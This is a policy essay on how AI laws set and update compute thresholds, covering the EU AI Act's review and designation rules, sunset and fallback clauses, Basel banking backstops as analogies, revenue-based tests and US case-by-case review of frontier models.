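The EU AI Act has review clauses but no general expiry date. European Commission's *Article 112* lists what the Commission must examine and when.

| Date | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The headings for high-risk uses, transparency duties, supervision and the AI Office's powers |
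| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, with a proposal for changes "where appropriate" |

None of these entries names the compute threshold. The Commission also has a general duty to propose changes in light of new technology, but that duty has no deadline. If the full review in 2029 is the first to deal with the threshold, the number will be more than five and a half years old. At the growth rates used earlier, the largest training runs would by then be about 5,000 times larger than when negotiators chose the number, and reaching a fixed capability would take about a five-hundredth of the compute. By the next full review four years later, training runs would have grown another 410-fold.

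The Commission must also report on its separate power to amend the threshold. That report is due by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the power's first five-year period ends, and may be the Commission's first scheduled occasion to explain why it has or hasn't changed the threshold.

Reviews can accompany real changes. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's recitals mention the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review. But they also point to the widespread use of such systems, which would probably have led legislators to act even without a review clause.

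The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Duties for systems on the list of high-risk uses moved by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for systems in regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

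The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) change neither the review dates in Article 112 nor the compute threshold. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments also left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

The postponement is nevertheless a warning about deadlines. Duties were about to begin before companies had the standards they needed, which few people wanted, and within eight months legislators moved the date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels had only given itself more time. A legislature could likewise extend an expiring compute threshold unchanged for another year or two.

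### Expiry dates in American AI laws

Utah successfully renewed its AI Policy Act of 2024. The act required businesses to tell customers in some situations that they were dealing with generative AI, and it was due to expire on 1 May 2025. That spring the legislature extended it to July 2027 and, in a companion bill, narrowed the disclosure duties. However, the law has no compute threshold, and a small state legislature can pass such a bill more easily than Congress can.

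An expiry date can also limit deregulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Had it become law, the states would have automatically regained their powers in 2035, and AI companies would have needed a new vote to prevent that.

### When expiry would produce a new number

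The claim that expiry forces an update assumes that legislators will act before the date and that they will change the number when they do. In the chemical case, they left the number unchanged in every extension, and in 2023 they failed to act before the date.

An unwanted default helps with the first step only if the people who dislike it can prevent it. Chemical companies, CISA and nearly the whole House disliked the lapse, but none of them could make the Senate vote. Legislators had much more reason to spend time on the tax cuts, because millions of voters would have noticed a tax rise. Few voters would notice if an AI developer no longer had to publish a safety framework. A frontier AI law protects the public from rare events, so its beneficiaries are scattered and may not know that it is about to expire. Some developers might lobby to keep it, as chemical companies did, but the chemical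 companies' support was not enough to prevent the lapse.

The second step depends on whether somebody has a better number ready. If a state agency had a draft threshold and current figures on training compute and model capabilities, the legislature could adopt that threshold in the renewal bill. California's yearly recommendations could supply such a draft. Without one, legislators who have a few weeks left will probably extend the old number, because any new one would start an argument about whether the law is meant to cover the leading models or models that pose a fixed level of danger.

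Putting a sunset clause on the whole law is a risky way to update a threshold. Every duty in the law lapses unless legislators renew it, so opponents can demand weaker duties in return for renewal. A sunset on the threshold alone keeps the rest of the law out of that negotiation, provided the fallback rule doesn't leave the law without effect.

### Falling back to a stricter number

Suppose a state law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for two years, and the threshold then falls to 10²⁵ unless someone sets a new one. A developer whose model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties now but will have them once the threshold falls, so it has a reason to ask for an update and provide figures that would support one. If the whole law expired instead, that developer would gain nothing by asking, and its larger competitors would do best by waiting for the law to expire.

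This fallback is also roughly right for a law about a fixed danger. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years, so the threshold should drop from 10²⁶ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If no one acted, the law would still cover roughly the capabilities it was written for.

The same clause would work badly in a law about the leading models. Training runs are growing 4.5-fold a year, so after two years the right threshold would be about 2 × 10²⁷, and the fallback would be 200 times too low. A small regulator would have to supervise many ordinary models, and companies would have good grounds to complain. This pressure might lead to a quick update, but without one, the law would be worse than if the old threshold had stayed.

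A stricter fallback also shifts the power to obstruct to legislators who want the stricter threshold. One who prefers 10²⁵ would only have to block the new number, just as Paul only had to object to the renewal. The law could require any new number six months before the old one expires and exempt training runs already under way, so that the threshold doesn't change for developers mid-run.

Letting an agency prevent the fallback without a vote in the legislature would help. Congress tried this with hazardous waste. The EPA had been two years late with its first rules under a 1976 waste law, so in 1984 Congress set a series of deadlines for standards on treating waste before burial. If the EPA had no standard for a listed waste by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer dispose of that waste on land. Industry needed the standards, the EPA had the power to issue them, and it did so by the deadline.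 In 1992 a federal court struck down some of them because they did not meet the law's requirements.

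## Backstop measures, company-based tests and case-by-case designation

Indexation and sunset clauses can replace an outdated number, but they do little to stop firms from pushing down the quantity being measured. Banking regulators faced that problem after the financial crisis, as evidence grew that banks using internal models understated their risk. They kept the models and added two cruder limits for cases where a model's result is too low.

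### Two limits on what a bank's models can save

The first limit is the leverage ratio, which the Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* describes as a simple "backstop" to the risk-based requirements:

Leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital / total exposure ≥ 3%

Tier 1 capital is the part of a bank's capital that absorbs losses first, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Total exposure is everything the bank has lent or invested, plus derivatives and commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. Exposures are not weighted by risk, so a government bond counts as much as a loan of the same size to a struggling property developer.

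The second limit is the output floor. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* tells a bank with approved models to work out its risk-weighted assets twice, once with the models and once with the standard weights:

Risk-weighted assets = the higher of the modelled total and 72.5% of the standard total

Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 50 where the standard method gives 100. Since 72.5 per cent of 100 is more than 50, the bank has to use 72.5. If it has capital of 5, its capital ratio falls from 10 per cent to 6.9 per cent, which is below the 8 per cent minimum, although its loans and capital have not changed.

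Suppose also that the bank's total exposure is 120. The minimum for Tier 1 capital is 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets, so the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Calculation | Tier 1 capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 6% × 50 | 3.0 |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × 120 | 3.6 |
| Output floor | 6% × 72.5 | 4.35 |

The bank has to meet the strictest of the three. If it adjusted its models to give 40 instead of 50, it would still need 4.35. It therefore still gains by lowering its estimate from 100 to 72.5, but not by lowering it further.

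Applying the floor to the bank's total also weakens it, because high estimates for some loans can offset low estimates for others. In the German loans that Behn and colleagues studied, banks' own estimates for the safest quarter implied capital of 1.9 per 100 lent, while actual defaults implied 6.1. If the standard weight for these loans is 100 per cent, a floor on that quarter alone would have required 5.8 and closed nearly all of the gap. But a bank with equal amounts in all four quarters would have needed an average of 6.5 on its own estimates, which is already above 5.8. The floor would therefore have changed nothing, even though actual defaults implied 9.4.

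The Basel Committee's timetable also phases in the floor, from 50 per cent in 2023 to 72.5 per cent in 2028. At 50 per cent, the bank in the example would have had no extra requirement. Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that US regulators proposed in March 2026 to drop the double calculation. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, the American plan does not apply the floor to trading risk, where banks could still use models.

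GlobalCapital's 2016 commentary *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* accepted the leverage ratio as a check on banks' models but argued that a high floor would leave banks with little reason to maintain them. Supervisors would also lose insight into how banks think about risk, which they gain by examining the models. This is a fair objection to a floor of 90 per cent, one of the levels then under discussion, but it is weaker at 72.5 per cent, where a good model can still cut a bank's requirement by more than a quarter.

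### Which ratio predicted bank failures

A crude measure is worth adding only if it contains information that the sensitive one has lost. In a 2012 paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche tested this on 589 banks in 16 countries. They asked whether figures from the end of 2005, when few people expected a crisis, and from the end of 2006, when trouble was more visible, could have identified the 178 banks that failed or needed rescue between 2007 and 2010.

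In the 2005 figures, average risk weights helped predict which banks would get into trouble and the leverage ratio did not, but in the 2006 figures only the leverage ratio did. Mariathasan and Merrouche concluded that risk weights are informative in quiet times but that banks under stress manipulate them, which makes them unreliable when supervisors most need them. The reversal appeared among weakly capitalised banks and in countries that adopted Basel II early. In the United States, Japan and South Korea, which adopted it later, both measures were useful in both years.

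There are reasons for caution. Most countries were due to apply Basel II only from January 2007, so banks' use of approved models can hardly explain all of a change that was visible by the end of 2006. Most of the 178 cases were injections of public money into banks that survived. Mariathasan and Merrouche suggest that governments looked at leverage when deciding which banks to support. If so, the ratio partly predicted official decisions. Neither measure predicted anything among banks with more than $50 billion in assets, although these banks are the most likely to use internal models.

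The study supports using both measures more than it supports replacing one with the other. A regulator who had kept only the leverage ratio would have missed the warning in the 2005 risk weights. Theory also supports combining them. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite Jürg Blum, who showed in 2008 that a leverage requirement can make banks report risk more truthfully, because they save less capital by understating it.

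### The pull towards riskier assets

The leverage ratio has the same drawback as Basel I's flat weights, because a bank can earn more on its capital by swapping safe assets for risky ones. In 1981 American regulators required banks to hold capital of at least 5.5 per cent of total assets, however risky those assets were. By 1987 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was complaining that such rules encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe assets, and this concern helped lead to Basel I's risk weights.

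Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, looked for the same behaviour when the United States brought back a leverage rule for its largest banks. They compared the 15 banks under the new rule with the 18 next largest. After regulators settled the details in 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. Higher yields usually mean higher risk, and the data on individual securities suggest that the banks bought riskier ones instead of just selling safe ones. Choi and colleagues found no similar shift in lending.

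The banks did not become riskier overall, apparently because those closest to the limit also raised their capital, but they did not clearly become safer either. Grill, Lang and Smith are more optimistic about Europe, finding that a leverage requirement leads banks to take slightly more risk but that the extra capital more than makes up for it. Leverage and risk-based requirements each limit the gaming that the other encourages. In both studies, the risk-based rules were still in force and limited how far banks could move into risky assets.

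### Joining a second test with "and" or "or"

Legislators can also add a second test to a compute threshold, but the effect depends on whether one test is enough or both are needed. Under the banking rules, a bank is in breach if it fails either test. Similarly, the EU AI Act's duties for systemic risk can apply to a model because of its compute or because of a decision by the European Commission. New York's law and Anthropic's proposal instead apply only when a model exceeds a compute threshold and its developer exceeds a financial one.

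The table applies both designs to four invented models, with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the financial tests from Anthropic's proposal.

| Developer and model | Compute alone | Compute and company size | Compute or designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small start-up, 3 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Large company, 4 × 10²⁴, unusually capable | Exempt | Exempt | Covered if designated |
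| Small start-up, 4 × 10²⁴, unusually capable | Exempt | Exempt | Covered if designated |

Adding a second test with "and" can only shorten the list of covered models, while adding it with "or" can only lengthen it. A financial test added with "and" therefore helps against over-capture as training runs grow, but only designation can cover a dangerous model that better algorithms have moved below the compute threshold.

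The two designs also differ in how easily developers can game them. If a law applies only to developers that meet both tests, a developer can escape it by getting below whichever threshold is easier to avoid, but if meeting either test is enough, it has to get below both. By this standard, designation is a backstop measure, while the revenue tests in American law are exemptions.

### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

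Designation can begin with the Commission or with the scientific panel, whose independent experts the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

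Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the list of criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It includes:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, autonomy and the tools the model can use;
- the number of registered users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 business users in the EU.

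The European Commission can therefore consider much that a compute count misses. A student model might inherit most of its teacher's abilities, or a small model might be very good at designing proteins. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The reach criterion covers a different danger, that thousands of businesses come to depend on one model, even if it is not especially powerful.

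DeepSeek-V3 is a good candidate for designation, since training it took only about a third of the threshold compute. Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's sudden success had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold. Lowering it far enough to catch one efficient model would also have caught many ordinary ones. The Commission could instead have designated that model alone.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how much evidence a designation needs or how long one takes. The scientific panel was only six months old, and the Commission was occupied with other matters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) places the first test of the Commission's new powers in October, over safety incidents at AI laboratories.

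The figure of 10,000 business users is itself a threshold that a developer could try to stay below. If it publishes a model for anyone to download without an account, it has no registered users, however many companies run the model. If it sells through a cloud provider, it might argue that the customers are registered with someone else. These tactics are less useful than they would be under a fixed rule, because the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds, and a developer who can't tell which criterion will decide the case doesn't know what to adjust.

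Honest developers have the same difficulty. A company can estimate its compute before a training run, but it can't predict a designation that depends on benchmark results and later sales. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider ask for reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons. Equal treatment is also hard to guarantee when a 36-person unit decides which models to examine. The unit will probably look at famous models first and may miss an obscure one with the same abilities.

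The Commission also needs evidence from developers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly determine what "frontier" means and need not disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make companies easier to compare. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations, so it need not accept a provider's account, but it has to know which model to ask about.

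A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not convinced, the duties apply.

DLA Piper explains that such an argument is hard to win because the provider has to prove that the model doesn't pose the risk, not just that safeguards reduce it. The provider may even have to rule out abilities that nobody has yet seen in the model. Because safeguards don't count, a developer can't game the rule by training a dangerous model to refuse questions. But a model's poor test results could still help its developer's case, so developers have a reason not to try very hard when they test their own models.

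Rebuttal should become easier for a model as more advanced models appear, because the Act's test is a comparison with the most advanced ones. It could therefore correct some of the over-capture caused by the fixed 10²⁵ threshold, but only one model at a time. Drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. If a third of them deserved an exemption, the Commission would have to judge 55 cases under a procedure meant for exceptional ones.

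### Company size as a test

One argument for regulating companies is that many safety decisions apply across a developer's models. A developer protects all its models' parameters with the same security system, and the same managers decide how much testing is enough. It may also use its strongest model internally for months before releasing anything. If a law covered everything a large AI company does, nobody would need to decide how to divide a teacher model's compute among twenty student models.

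Company size may also be harder to game. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball contrasted compute, which companies already want to reduce, with company size, which they generally want to increase. A developer that halved its revenue to avoid a safety framework would lose much more than it gained. Ball acknowledged that size thresholds in banking law have also caused incentive problems.

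But these advantages mostly require a law that uses company size instead of compute. American state laws require both tests to be met, so they don't cover a large company's efficient models, apparently including most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

A revenue test also misses developers that spend heavily before they sell anything. Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, has no product, and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In New York it has no duties, because its revenue is below $500 million. In California it has only the basic duties. Anthropic's proposal would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion on research. Accepting either revenue or spending covers more developers than a revenue test alone, but still fewer than a rule with no financial condition.

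Even $1 billion is a high threshold compared with the cost of a training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $38 million in late 2026, based on price estimates that Erben and colleagues cite. Salaries and failed experiments cost far more than the final run, but a company spending $300 million a year could plausibly train such a model and remain exempt.

Financial thresholds also go out of date. If each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute and a given capability needs a third as much compute, the cost of training a model to that capability falls to about a quarter each year. After three years, a capability that cost $1 billion would cost about $15 million. A fixed sum of money therefore goes out of date faster than a fixed amount of compute in a law about a fixed danger, but more slowly in a law about the leading companies, because the cost of the largest runs would grow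 only about 3.3-fold a year while their compute grows 4.5-fold.

A company could most easily escape a revenue test by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. California prevents this by adding the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. The outcome is less clear when a rich company holds only a minority stake in an independent laboratory and pays it to train a model, because the laboratory's own revenue may be small and the investor is not the developer. California also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise from $100 million to $2 billion in a year does not have the duties of a large developer until the following January.

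Anthropic's proposal counts only AI-related revenue, which creates an accounting problem. A search company that adds AI answers to its results could attribute its advertising income to either AI or search, while a company that sells only access to a model would have to count all its revenue.

Regulators can check a company's total revenue from audited accounts, so this test provides much more certainty than designation does. Its main drawback is unequal treatment, since two developers can release equally dangerous models and only the richer one has to publish a safety framework. Legislators may accept that because small companies find paperwork harder to afford, but that reason is unrelated to the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to state their goal clearly before choosing a threshold, and to be ready to replace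 the metric as well as the number.

### Government discretion in the United States

A government can also choose which models to examine without publishing a threshold. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that a licensing system resulted. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

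Officials who can designate models case by case can react to a worrying ability on the day they learn of it, whatever the model's compute or its developer's revenue. Developers also have no fixed number to stay just below, so their models shouldn't bunch under one. Better algorithms can't make the rule outdated as long as officials keep up with them.

Developers can still influence the outcome by other means. Officials learn about a model largely from its developer, so a company that expects an unfavourable decision may test or publish less. It could also keep a strong model for internal use, which a review before release would not cover. When the decision depends on officials' judgement, a company may gain more from good relations with them than from making its model safer.

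Without a published test, developers lose a great deal of certainty. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days, and a developer planning a release can't tell whether the same could happen to its own. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat rivals alike, because they don't know which models the government reviewed or why. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

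Discretion can be more transparent than this. The European Commission must apply published criteria when it designates a model, and Article 52 requires it to keep a public list of models with systemic risk. Anthropic's proposal would let the US government block a dangerous release, but only for models and companies above stated thresholds. Developers below those thresholds would know they were safe from intervention, including a small company with a dangerous, efficiently trained model.
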